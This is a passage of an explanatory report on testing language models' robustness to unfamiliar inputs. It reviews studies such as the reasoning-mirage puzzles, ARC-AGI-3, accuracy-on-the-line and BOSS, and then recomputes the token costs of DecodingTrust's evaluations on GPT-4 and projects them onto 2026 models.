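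Showing the models the original problem and its solution helped nearly all of them on the simple variants. On the hard variants, it corrected many errors but also caused new ones when the resemblance to the original problem misled the models, and most gained less than 5 points overall.

### Small models with known training data

None of these tests can show exactly what a commercial model had already learned. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on artificial puzzles. The puzzles use strings of letters and two operations. The first, f₁, moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The second, f₂, moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. A model must apply two operations in order and write out its working and the final string.

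| Example of training puzzles | Test puzzles | Fully correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ then f₁ | The same | 100% |
| All pairs except f₂ then f₂ | f₂ then f₂ | 0.01% |
| f₁ then f₁ | f₁ and f₂ | 0% |
| f₁ then f₁ | f₂ then f₂ | 0% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. The last two rows do little to support this, because the models had never seen f₂, and a person who had never learned what f₂ meant would fail too. The second row is a fairer test, since the models had practised f₂ both before and after f₁. When they had to use f₂ twice, they got the working right every time but nearly always gave the wrong final answer.

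In another experiment, the models were trained on one order of the two operations and tested on the other. Every final answer was right, but all the written steps were wrong. The models had evidently followed the order they were trained on, regardless of the instruction, and still got the right answers because the order does not affect the result. APPLE, for example, becomes CCYRN either way. Neither a right answer nor correct written steps guarantees the other.

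The team also gives a mathematical bound on how much a shift can hurt:

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ) ÷ 2n)

Here B is the largest possible error on one item, n is the number of training examples, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. Δ measures the difference between the two distributions, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they do not overlap. If B is 1 and Δ is 0.02, the shift can add at most 4 percentage points to the error. The bound therefore guarantees that a small shift does little harm. A large shift may also do little harm, but once Δ reaches 0.5, the middle term alone equals B and the bound allows any error. This applies to the puzzles with unseen pairs of operations, where Δ is 1.

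It is unclear how far these findings apply to large models. A model trained on two letter operations has had little chance to learn how to combine operations in general, while a commercial model has been trained on thousands of procedures in many combinations. Zhao and colleagues report that performance also depended on the training distribution when they fine-tuned existing models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. But they found the failures easy to repair, as a model quickly learned to solve new puzzles when these made up about 0.015 percent of the data used for further training. The experiments show that fluent working can come from a memorised routine, but not how often this happens in a large model.

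### What would count as reasoning?

Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a new goal. They suspect that the models of 2024 could not do this and instead reproduced steps from their training data. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025), which also alters mathematical problems, similarly describes models as solving problems by complex pattern matching.

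Zhang and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite, that sufficiently strong models probably learn elementary reasoning even when they have also seen the test. Phi-2 lost 6 points on the new word problems but still solved half of them, which it could not have done by reciting answers. Mistral Large was the only model in its family with no sign of a drop. It seems unlikely that its developer kept GSM8K out of the training data for that model alone, so it had probably seen the test too.

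The two sides disagree partly about what "pattern matching" means. If it means recalling particular problems, GPT-4o's steady scores on new numbers and new questions are evidence against pattern matching. If it means applying a general method learned from many examples, the scores are compatible with pattern matching, but the term then also covers much of what pupils do in mathematics lessons, and no accuracy score could settle the question. Wu and colleagues avoid choosing a definition by treating reasoning and reciting as the ends of a continuum. Researchers can then measure how far a method extends, for instance from base 10 to base 9, without deciding whether it counts as reasoning.

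### Games with no instructions

The ARC-AGI tests require the model to work out a rule from examples, whereas the tests discussed so far specify the task. In the first version, from 2019, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the model must produce the missing half of another pair. Early language models did badly on these puzzles, but reasoning models later made rapid progress.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, argues that some of this progress came from training on very similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent millions of puzzles, check the solutions with a program and train on the successful ones. The foundation reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its working. ARC uses these colour codes, but the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC. This is convincing evidence that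 the model had trained on ARC material, but it does not show how much the training raised its score, and the public puzzles had been online for years.

The third version replaces the puzzles with simple games on a 64-by-64 grid. A player sees the grid, chooses an action and sees the result, but receives no instructions or goal. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones. To keep the games distinct, the designers checked whether a single program that solved two of them could be much shorter than two separate programs. If it could, the games were probably too similar. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) had earlier described this version as the first major change of format since 2019.

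People could solve every game, while the leading AI systems scored below 1 percent in March 2026. The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people need, so a system that takes many more actions earns little credit for finishing a level. A score below 1 percent therefore does not mean that a system completed fewer than 1 percent of the levels. The figure also predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so it does not measure what the strongest models of December 2026 can do.

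The software around a model can matter a great deal in such games. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program that maps the states it has reached and explores actions systematically, without any training. On six preview games, it solved a median of 30 out of 52 levels, far more than agents built on leading language models, and it came third on the private leaderboard. The language models therefore probably struggled partly because they had trouble keeping track of what they had tried.

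The preview results do not carry over directly to the final test, which penalises long searches. But the final rules count only moves in the game, not a model's reasoning or tool use. A program that remembers earlier screens for the model could save it many moves without being penalised, so two models' results are comparable only if both had the same help.

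## Does ordinary accuracy already predict out-of-distribution accuracy?

A model's score on an ordinary test often predicts its score on unfamiliar inputs very well for image classifiers, but much more roughly for language models. A reliable prediction would let testers skip much of the extra work. Ordinary scores can rank language models correctly when the changes to the inputs are mild, but they don't reliably predict how much accuracy a model will lose. The same model can lose 5 points to one change and 16 to another.

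### A line through many models

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 image models and tested each on data like its training data and on data that differed from it. In one comparison, they trained 1,060 models on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, and tested them on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2, a newer collection that other researchers had assembled in nearly the same way. Plotted by their two accuracies, the models lay almost exactly on a straight line (R² = 0.997, where 1 is a perfect fit). Old methods such as logistic regression followed the same line as modern neural networks. Training a model for longer or on more pictures moved it along the line but not off it.

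The line is straight only when accuracy is plotted on a stretched scale, commonly the logit, log(a ÷ (1 − a)), where a is the accuracy. On this scale, going from 98 to 99 percent, which halves the errors, covers about the same distance as going from 80 to 89 percent.

Some shifts did not follow this pattern. In Camelyon17, models look for tumours in images of tissue, and the shifted images come from a hospital that was not in the training data. Ordinary accuracy barely predicted accuracy at the new hospital, which ranged from about 50 percent, the level of random guessing, to 95 percent among models that scored 95 percent on familiar hospitals.

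### Effective robustness

When such a line exists, researchers can ask whether a model does better on shifted data than its ordinary accuracy would suggest. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call the difference effective robustness:

effective robustness = OOD accuracy − OOD accuracy predicted by the line

They give the example of one model that falls from 80 to 75 percent under a shift and another that falls from 90 to 76. Suppose, for illustration, that the line for other models is:

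logit(OOD accuracy) = logit(ordinary accuracy) − 0.8

It predicts 64.2 percent for the first model and 80.2 percent for the second. The first therefore has an effective robustness of +10.8 points and the second −4.2, although the second gets slightly more of the shifted items right. The second model is the better choice for someone who only wants correct answers. Effective robustness is more useful to researchers who want to know whether a training method specifically helps with unfamiliar inputs.

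A method can raise effective robustness while making a model less accurate on shifted data. Taori and colleagues found that models trained to resist adversarial changes had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one test with video frames. But for one common type of network, this training lowered accuracy on the shifted frames by an average of 8.5 points.

The measure needs scores from many models. Two models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *DecodingTrust*, are not enough to establish a line, because a line passes through any two points. The measure also needs an agreed ordinary test. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) calls the usual version "single-ID" because it relies on one in-distribution test set. That works for models trained on the same images, but companies train language models on different, mostly secret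 data, so a test that is ordinary for one model may be unusual for another.

### The line for text

*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) looked for a similar line in more than 350 models that answer questions. The ordinary test was SQuAD, the Wikipedia reading test, and the other 15 datasets drew on sources such as newspapers, Reddit and medical articles. Fully fine-tuned models followed one trend, and their size and architecture made little difference to their robustness. Training methods designed to improve robustness didn't move models off the trend either.

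Models prompted with the task, with or without demonstrations, lay well above that trend. The best fine-tuned model scored over 10 points higher on SQuAD than the best model using demonstrations, but the two scored about the same on the other datasets. Fine-tuning seems to specialise a model. When Awadalla and colleagues raised the number of training examples for GPT-style models from 16 to 1,024, effective robustness fell. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, had observed that pretrained models had effective robustness partway through fine-tuning but lost it by the end.

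Another, simpler explanation is that a prompted model has not trained specifically on SQuAD, so it has less of an advantage to lose when the questions come from other sources.

### BOSS

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, thought that earlier tests used shifts that were too easy, and criticised one for choosing datasets mainly by popularity. For their own benchmark, BOSS, they required clearly different datasets and challenging shifts. BOSS covers five tasks, each with one large, varied dataset for training and ordinary testing and three others for OOD testing. For sentiment, the ordinary dataset is Amazon reviews, and the OOD datasets include film reviews. Difficult shifts make it easier to tell models apart, but the average drop in performance on BOSS probably overstates what a typical user would see.

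The team varied the size of the models, the number of training examples, the length of training and the number of adjustable parameters, then plotted OOD scores against ordinary ones. Three patterns appeared:

- **Straight line.** Both scores rose together, but the OOD score rose more slowly, so the gap widened as models improved.
- **Bent line.** In question answering, the OOD score rose slowly up to a turning point and much faster after it. Models may learn shortcuts first and the task itself later.
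- **V shape.** Mostly when judging whether one sentence follows from another, the OOD score fell at first and then rose. The suspected shortcut is counting the words that the sentences share.

In one case, as models got better at detecting toxic remarks in Civil Comments, a collection of online comments, their OOD score on AdvCivil, an adversarial version, only fell. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels in the training data, combined with irrelevant features, can be enough to produce such a negative relationship. A line fitted only to weak models could therefore get the direction of the trend wrong for strong ones.

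Yuan and colleagues also compared small fine-tuned models with larger prompted ones. The small models were T5-base for most tasks and DeBERTa-base for finding names. The prompted models included GPT-3.5 and text-davinci-003, an earlier OpenAI model, and the prompts for both contained demonstrations from the ordinary dataset. The table gives scores out of 100, with OOD scores averaged over each task's three datasets.

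| Task | Fine-tuned, ordinary | Fine-tuned, OOD | text-davinci-003, ordinary | text-davinci-003, OOD | GPT-3.5, ordinary | GPT-3.5, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 90.9 | 57.5 | 84.6 | 73.7 | 87.8 | 72.5 |
| Toxic comments | 88.6 | 59.6 | 78.2 | 68.3 | 60.2 | 70.4 |
| Whether a sentence follows | 89.4 | 45.5 | 71.2 | 53.2 | 68.1 | 49.5 |
| Finding names | 79.9 | 54.2 | 48.6 | 48.5 | 40.2 | 43.7 |
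| Question answering | 93.1 | 50.8 | 82.3 | 60.6 | 82.8 | 55.1 |

The fine-tuned models did better on every ordinary test but had the lower OOD average in four of the five tasks. Choosing a model by its ordinary score would therefore usually have meant choosing the worse one for unfamiliar text. Yuan and colleagues conclude that large models did better on most OOD datasets. That is true of text-davinci-003, which did better on 9 of the 15, but not of GPT-3.5, which did better on only 7. Their paper gives two sets of scores for the fine-tuned toxicity model, but these counts are the same with either set.

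GPT-3.5 scored higher on the OOD datasets than on the ordinary one in toxic comment detection and named entity recognition. The datasets were labelled ordinary or OOD according to what the small models had trained on, so the OOD ones were not necessarily unfamiliar to GPT-3.5. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that contamination may have raised the large models' scores.

### One kind of robustness as a forecast of another

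The December 2024 study by Yang and colleagues gives little support for replacing an OOD test with an adversarial test that someone has already run, because it found a different relationship between the two in each of its three models. Its "correlations" are also weaker evidence than the word suggests, since each is the slope of a line through one model's scores under three or four conditions, such as with and without a method for cleaning the input.

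For Llama 2 13B, cleaning the input lowered accuracy on one adversarial benchmark from 77.4 to 58.3 percent but raised it on product reviews from 75.7 to 80.5. The team says the adversarial benchmark strongly influenced the model's negative correlation. They also rescaled every set of scores to run from 0 to 1, so Mixtral's 4-point range on product reviews counted as much as its 23-point range on medical cases. One of Llama 2 7B's accuracies on the medical cases is probably a misprint, because it is listed as 60 percent with a recall of 16 percent, while accuracy and recall match in every other entry of that table. If the wrong figure was used in the calculation, the slope for that model is also wrong.

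Even a model's score on one OOD test may not predict its score on another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two families of open models, OPT and OLMo 2, to judge how pairs of sentences relate. They tested each model on seven OOD datasets at several points during training. They then calculated how far each OOD score was above or below what they would expect given the model's ordinary score at that point, and checked whether these differences rose and fell together across datasets.

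The remainders moved together for some pairs of datasets and in opposite directions for others, which suggests that robustness is not a single quality. The same pair could also behave differently in different models. OPT 30B scored 86.0 percent on one OOD dataset and 49.7 percent on another, where guessing would give 50. The study covers only one task and models of up to 32 billion parameters, so large commercial models may be more consistent.

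*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) reports a model's accuracy on a task about prices. Accuracy fell from 96 to 91 percent when the currency format changed, but to 80 percent when the text contained typing errors. Ordinary accuracy was the same in both cases, so it could not have predicted the difference.

### Newer models

Recent results suggest that ordinary scores predict the order of models better than the size of their losses. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) gave four models 4,473 altered questions at five levels of severity. The models kept their order through the first four levels, where accuracy fell only gently. The table shows accuracy in percent before any change and at the fifth level:

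| Model | Unchanged questions | Fifth level |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98 | 65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94 | 46 |
| GPT-4o mini | 89 | 41 |
| Phi-4-mini | 72 | 41 |

GPT-4o mini started 17 points above Phi-4-mini and ended with the same score. The fifth level includes questions with impossible premises, which every model handled very badly. The ordinary test did not measure whether a model notices that a question makes no sense, which is a different skill from answering a badly worded question.

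A model's settings can also affect its robustness. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.4 had nearly the same accuracy on clean text with and without its "thinking" mode. When keyboard errors were added, it lost an average of 14.7 points with thinking on and about 9 with it off. The paper concludes that reasoning makes a model more fragile, but it used only 100 questions per task, so chance could explain some of the difference.

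### Forecasting from loss

Developers can also use loss, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the correct text. Loss changes smoothly during training, whereas accuracy may stay at the level of guessing for a long time.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared losses on general text and on test questions across more than 6,000 saved versions of models. The two followed a curve:

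test loss ≈ K × (general loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

Here E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses a model could reach on each kind of text, and the researchers fit K and κ to the data. Changing the training data moved the curve substantially, but changing the model's size or architecture made little difference. A curve fitted to one company's models may therefore be wrong for another's. A good fit also doesn't guarantee a useful model, since one type of model followed the curve on a set of science questions without ever doing better than guessing.

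*SuperValid* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of changing training data by measuring loss on new, deliberately shifted text. One language model extracts the main concepts from existing test questions, and a search program finds web text about them. A second model discards irrelevant passages, and the first model expands the rest into new explanations, questions and solutions. The process produced 86,102 texts in six areas, including knowledge, mathematics and programming.

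The team then used a model's loss on these texts, L, to predict its average score on ordinary benchmarks in the same area:

predicted score = γ + (1 − γ) ÷ (1 + exp(α × (L − β)))

Here γ is the score from guessing, α sets the curve's steepness, and β sets its midpoint. If guessing gives 25 percent, a model with L = β should score 62.5 percent. The average squared error was 0.00151, or a typical error of about 4 percentage points. When the developers changed the training data partway through training, the relationship between ordinary loss and benchmark scores shifted abruptly, but the relationship between SuperValid loss and those scores stayed nearly the same.

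SuperValid uses shifted text to predict ordinary scores, but a buyer worried about unfamiliar inputs needs the reverse. Its texts are based on concepts from the benchmarks it predicts, so it could predict scores on unrelated tasks less accurately. The method requires the probability a model gives to each token of a text, and Sun and colleagues tested only models with openly available parameters. It could still save developers many benchmark tests when they choose between training runs.

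### When the forecast fails

Forecasts of OOD accuracy become unreliable when ordinary accuracy approaches 100 percent. Suppose the line is logit(OOD accuracy) = logit(ordinary accuracy) − 2. It predicts OOD accuracy of 86.9 percent for a model with ordinary accuracy of 98 percent, and 93.1 percent for one with 99 percent. On a 500-question test, the one-point difference in ordinary accuracy is only five answers and could easily be due to chance, yet it changes the forecast by about 6 points.

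*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) shows that models with similar scores on one test can differ much more on another. Among 34 leading models, the five best at a coding test were within 1.3 points of each other but 9.1 points apart on graduate-level science questions. Despite a correlation of 0.72 between the two scores across all 34 models, a forecast of the science score from the coding score had a margin of 16.2 points in either direction. The two tests measure different skills, so forecasts between two versions of the same task should be more accurate.

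Contamination also distorts the forecast by inflating the ordinary score. A model that would otherwise score 80 percent on the ordinary test might get 90 because it has trained on some of the questions. The line from the earlier example then predicts an OOD score of 80.2 percent, instead of the 64.2 percent that the model's true ability would suggest. The model looks unusually fragile only because its ordinary score is too high. Practice on similar tasks can have the same effect without any copied questions. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) found that two mathematics tests ranked models quite differently, but the rankings agreed much better once every model had some practice on the task before its test.

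Researchers can check for contamination by using models' scores on an older test to predict their scores on a newer one. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) did this for 90 models, using scores on MATH-500, an older set of mathematics problems, to predict scores on AIME 2025, a competition from February 2025. Models released after the competition could have trained on its questions. They scored slightly higher than predicted, but the difference could be chance (p = 0.15). The check would miss contamination that raised both scores equally.

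Finally, a line fitted to one shift may not apply to another. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to artificial changes, such as added noise or blur, at best weakly predicted robustness on naturally different photographs. Likewise, a line fitted to misspelled reviews could poorly predict accuracy on reviews in another language.

### Whether to pay for a separate test

Ordinary accuracy is probably enough to shortlist models if they work in similar ways, their scores are not all close to the maximum, and the expected changes in the data are mild. It is a poor basis for choosing between a fine-tuned model and a prompted one, or for promising a customer a particular accuracy.

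A published line for predicting OOD accuracy from ordinary accuracy can save money only if others have already tested many similar models on the same shift. Otherwise, a buyer would have to run the OOD test on many models to predict the result for one, and testing that model directly would be cheaper.

The test is worth paying for when its result could change the decision. The model that scored 96 percent on the price task scored 91 percent after the currency format changed and 80 percent with typing errors. A buyer who needs 75 percent could accept it under either shift. A buyer who needs 85 percent could use it for the new currency format but not for text full of typing errors, and should test it on a sample of the text it will receive.

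## What did testing GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 cost?

Whether an OOD test is worth running also depends on its price. For the OOD part of *DecodingTrust*, Wang and colleagues estimate charges of $444.64 for GPT-4 and $28.70 for GPT-3.5 at the prices of 2023. They published the estimates with the prompt and token counts behind them, so that other researchers could judge whether they could afford similar experiments. The prompts and token counts were the same for both models:

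| Part of the test | Prompts | Prompt tokens | Completion tokens | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews in different styles | 9,592 | 664,660 | 95,920 | $1.52 | $25.69 |
| News questions from 2020 and 2023 | 1,118 | 135,635 | 11,180 | $0.29 | $4.74 |
| Reviews with demonstrations | 23,544 | 6,219,640 | 235,440 | $12.91 | $200.72 |
| News questions with demonstrations | 12,825 | 6,859,740 | 128,250 | $13.98 | $213.49 |
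| Total | 47,079 | 13,879,675 | 470,790 | $28.70 | $444.64 |

### From 1,990 source items to 47,079 prompts

The test used 872 film-review sentences, 855 news questions from 2020 and 263 from 2023, 1,990 source items in total. The team reused the items in many settings, so each model received an average of almost 24 prompts per item.

The style test used 872 original reviews and ten altered copies of each, for a total of 872 × 11 = 9,592 prompts. The news test without demonstrations used one prompt per question, for a total of 855 + 263 = 1,118.

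The team tested the reviews with demonstrations in nine settings. One paired the original reviews with plain demonstrations. The other eight used four rewritten styles (tweet, Shakespeare, Bible and poetry), each tested once with plain demonstrations and once with matching ones. The team ran each setting three times with different demonstrations, which required 872 × 9 × 3 = 23,544 prompts. The news questions with demonstrations came only from 2020. With five sources of demonstrations and three trials of each, they required 855 × 5 × 3 = 12,825 prompts.

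Because each added setting multiplies the number of prompts, a small addition to the design can be expensive. One more version of the reviews would have added 872 prompts to the style test and cost about $2 for GPT-4. Testing that version with both kinds of demonstrations, three times each, would have added another 5,232 prompts and about $45.

The prompt count for the news test appears to be too low. Wang and colleagues list 1,118 prompts, but they report results both with and without "I don't know" as an extra option, which should take 2,236. The second set would have added only about $5, or 1 percent, to the GPT-4 bill.

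### Reproducing the totals

The prices behind the estimates can be worked out from the table. Each row for GPT-4 gives one equation with two unknowns, the input price and the output price, so any two rows are enough to find both. The first and last rows give almost exactly $0.03 per thousand prompt tokens and $0.06 per thousand completion tokens. For GPT-3.5, a single price of $0.002 per thousand tokens fits every row. With tokens counted in thousands, multiplying each count by its price reproduces the GPT-4 total:

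(13,879.675 × $0.03) + (470.790 × $0.06) = $416.39 + $28.25 = $444.64

The same calculation for GPT-3.5 gives:

(13,879.675 + 470.790) × $0.002 = $28.70

Records from the time confirm these prices. Microsoft's *Introducing GPT-4 in Azure OpenAI Service* lists the same two GPT-4 prices for its cloud customers from 1 April 2023. They applied to the version that could handle about 8,000 tokens at once, while the version for longer texts cost twice as much. Wang and colleagues bought access directly from OpenAI, whose reference page for programmers, *GPT-4*, lists the same prices as $30 and $60 per million tokens.

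The GPT-3.5 estimate uses the price of $0.002 per thousand tokens given in OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*, which announced the version used in the test. OpenAI cut the input price to $0.0015 in June 2023, according to The Decoder's news report *OpenAI brings new features to the API of GPT-4 and GPT-3*. At that lower price, the GPT-3.5 bill would have been $21.76, about a quarter less.

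This agreement shows that the arithmetic is sound, but OpenAI may not have charged exactly these amounts. In every row, the number of completion tokens is exactly ten times the number of prompts. That would almost never happen with real answers, because some would have been a single word such as "positive" and others a sentence explaining why the model could not answer. The team evidently assumed an average of ten tokens per reply instead of counting them.

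The assumed answer length makes little difference, because completions account for only 6 percent of the GPT-4 estimate. The total would have been about $419 if every answer had been one token long, and about $473 if every answer had reached the team's 20-token limit for classification. The true charge for these prompts was therefore probably within about $30 of the published figure. A test that asked for explanations would have cost much more, about $840 for the same prompts at 150 tokens per answer.

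### Why demonstrations took most of the money

The two parts with demonstrations cost $414.21 for GPT-4, or 93 percent of its OOD bill, although they account for only 77 percent of the prompts. The remaining difference comes from the length of the prompts:

| Part of the test | Average prompt tokens | GPT-4 cost per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews in different styles | 69 | $2.68 |
| News questions | 121 | $4.24 |
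| Reviews with eight demonstrations | 264 | $8.53 |
| News questions with five demonstrations | 535 | $16.65 |

Eight reviews with their labels added about 195 tokens to a prompt. Five solved multiple-choice questions added over 400, because each included its answer options and some described whole scenarios. So the news questions with demonstrations cost more than the reviews with demonstrations, even though they needed little more than half as many prompts.

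Assuming that these prompts would have been as long as those in the first two rows without the demonstrations, the demonstrations made up about 9.9 million of the 13.9 million prompt tokens and cost about $297, or two thirds of the GPT-4 total. The other $117 spent on these two parts paid for sending the instructions and test items again, and for the answers.

GPT-4's most striking results came from less expensive tests. The style test, in which its errors tripled, cost $25.69, and the news test, in which it declined to answer most of the 2023 questions, cost $4.74. The team spent $200.72 testing GPT-4 on reviews with demonstrations, where matching the style of the examples made little difference. That was still worth knowing, since nobody could have been sure beforehand that the effect would be small. The same experiment on GPT-3.5 cost less than $13 and showed larger gains.

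### The other seven subjects

OOD robustness accounted for about 5 percent of the estimated cost of testing GPT-4 on all eight subjects in *DecodingTrust*. The table gives the published prompt counts and dollar estimates, with GPT-4's token counts in millions:

| Subject | Prompts | Prompt tokens | Completion tokens | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Share of GPT-4 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading demonstrations | 233,100 | 144.56 | 0.26 | $306.41 | $4,352.11 | 48.4% |
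| Toxicity | 49,200 | 10.97 | 15.80 | $78.14 | $2,158.97 | 24.0% |
| Stereotype bias | 3,456 | 0.77 | 12.96 | $27.46 | $800.58 | 8.9% |
| Fairness | 32,400 | 16.80 | 0.18 | $34.00 | $503.35 | 5.6% |
| OOD robustness | 47,079 | 13.88 | 0.47 | $28.70 | $444.64 | 4.9% |
| Privacy | 106,150 | 6.36 | 2.41 | $17.54 | $335.43 | 3.7% |
| Machine ethics | 21,869 | 6.80 | 0.37 | $15.31 | $242.29 | 2.7% |
| Adversarial robustness | 42,755 | 3.60 | 0.68 | $9.30 | $162.23 | 1.8% |
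| Total | 536,009 | | | $516.86 | $8,999.60 | 100% |

Nearly half of the GPT-4 total was spent testing whether misleading demonstrations (solved examples in the prompt) cause a model to answer wrongly. The largest part cost $2,400.58 and used examples in which a superficial pattern happened to match the answer. It took 120,000 prompts averaging 665 tokens. Another part, which cost $1,453.83, tested whether a trigger planted in the examples would later cause a wrong answer. Each of these two parts cost several times as much as the whole OOD test.

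The number of prompts is a poor guide to cost. The stereotype bias test had the fewest prompts but the third-highest cost. The privacy test used 31 times as many prompts and cost less than half as much. The stereotype test's token count corresponds to 25 answers per prompt at 150 tokens each, so completions account for 97 percent of its GPT-4 estimate. Toxicity was also expensive because the models wrote long passages, and the team generated 25 of them for many prompts to look for the worst one.

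The token columns are less consistent than the dollar columns. Multiplying the tokens by the 2023 prices gives the published GPT-4 cost to within about a cent for OOD robustness, misleading demonstrations, stereotype bias and privacy, but not for the other four subjects. In adversarial robustness and machine ethics, for example, the dollar figures include repeated runs, while the token figures count only one run.

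The toxicity figures are the most doubtful. Both token totals are exactly twice the sum of the subject's three parts, perhaps because someone added together the counts for the two models, which are identical. In two of those parts, the tokens listed for a single run would also cost twice the dollar amount given. If those token counts are right and the dollar amounts are wrong, the GPT-4 total for all eight subjects would be about $10,600 instead of $9,000, and the OOD share would be about 4 percent. The OOD figures do not have this problem.

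*DecodingTrust Appendices*, published with the 2024 edition of the study, repeats these estimates and adds a ninth subject, hallucination, at $4.91 for GPT-3.5 and $82.44 for GPT-4. In the hallucination tests, longer prompts cost more. GPT-4's answers to 2,000 questions cost $6.72 with no background information in the prompt, $21.12 with relevant information and $31.57 with distracting information.

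### What the estimates leave out

The estimates cover the tokens in a finished set of experiments on two models, but not the work of building the test. Before sending the altered reviews to GPT-4, the team had to choose the styles, run a paraphrasing model, write the instructions and decide how to classify answers that were neither "positive" nor "negative". They also had to collect the news questions and select demonstrations from five sources.

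Researchers usually try several prompts and repeat runs when a program fails or a connection breaks, but Wang and colleagues do not list any such runs. If they had discarded one complete OOD run for every one they kept, the actual charge for GPT-4 would have been about $889. Their estimates also omit the cost of testing six smaller open models, including Llama 2 7B Chat, for which the main expense would have been computer time rather than per-token charges.

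Checking the data could easily have cost more than running the test. The eight paraphrased copies of the reviews contain 6,976 sentences. A reader who took 15 seconds to judge each sentence's verdict would need 29 hours to check them all. At $20 an hour, that comes to about $580, more than the OOD charges for both models together. Having several readers check every sentence would multiply the cost.

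Staff time was almost certainly the largest expense, since very little paid work would have exceeded the token bill. The study had nineteen authors, and one eight-hour day from each would total 152 hours. The estimated OOD charges for both models, $473.34, would have covered those hours at only about $3 each. The labour cost of the OOD part can't be calculated from the published information, because the study covered seven other subjects and some authors surely contributed much more than others.

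Later users avoid most of this labour because the team released its data and code. Wang and colleagues wrote on Microsoft's website that a single command runs the complete evaluation on a new model. Someone still has to install the software, connect it to the model and check that it interprets the answers correctly, particularly if the new model phrases its refusals differently. Token charges therefore make up a larger share of the total cost of repeating the test than they did of the original study.

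### Was the test costly?

The OOD test was cheap for a funded research group, even on GPT-4, then one of the most expensive models available. Running it on GPT-4 cost $445, or about 22 cents per source item and just under one cent per prompt. That is a small sum for a project like that of Wang and colleagues, who acknowledge support from the National Science Foundation, the defence research agency DARPA and NASA, among others. A student paying out of pocket might reasonably find it expensive, but could have run the whole test on GPT-3.5 for less than $30.

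Testing GPT-4 on all eight subjects cost roughly $9,000, so "costly" is a fairer description of the full set than of OOD robustness alone. That paid for testing one fixed version of the model, and a developer would have had to pay it again to repeat every test after each update. Over ten updates, the repeated tests would have cost about $90,000 for all eight subjects and about $4,450 for OOD robustness.

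## What does such testing cost on current models?

Running the OOD part of *DecodingTrust* on GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, would cost about $130 if the model's replies were as short as the team assumed in 2023. If the model wrote 1,000 tokens per prompt, the test would cost about $1,994, more than four times the original $444.64. The difference comes from reasoning tokens, which a model produces before its answer.

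### The 2023 test at 2026 prices

The test sends 47,079 prompts containing about 13.88 million tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, costs $10 and $50, and GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model for everyday work, costs $2 and $10. GPT-4 cost $30 and $60 in 2023, so the price of OpenAI's leading model has fallen by almost three quarters for input but only a third for output.

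If t is the average number of output tokens per prompt, the bill for GPT-6.2 Astra is:

cost = (13.88 × $8) + (0.047079 × t × $40) = $111.04 + ($1.88 × t)

Each extra token in the average reply therefore adds $1.88. The table gives the total for several reply lengths:

| Output tokens per prompt | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, as assumed in 2023 | $162 | $130 | $32 |
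| 100 | $374 | $299 | $75 |
| 300 | $845 | $676 | $169 |
| 1,000 | $2,493 | $1,994 | $499 |
| 5,000 | $11,909 | $9,527 | $2,382 |

Testing GPT-6.2 Astra costs more than testing GPT-4 did if its replies average more than 177 tokens. The threshold is 130 tokens for GPT-6 Astra and 885 for GPT-6.2 Sol. These figures assume that the new models split the prompts into as many tokens as GPT-4 did, which may be slightly wrong.

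Anthropic's leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, has the same two prices as GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Prompt Caching*, and Claude Opus 5.5 costs half as much. Models with the same prices can still cost different amounts to test, because some use more tokens than others. In September, Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra and an earlier Claude model, Fable 5.1, the same overall score on its tests, but Fable used 78,000 output tokens per task and Astra used 27,000.

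### Why reasoning moves the cost to the output

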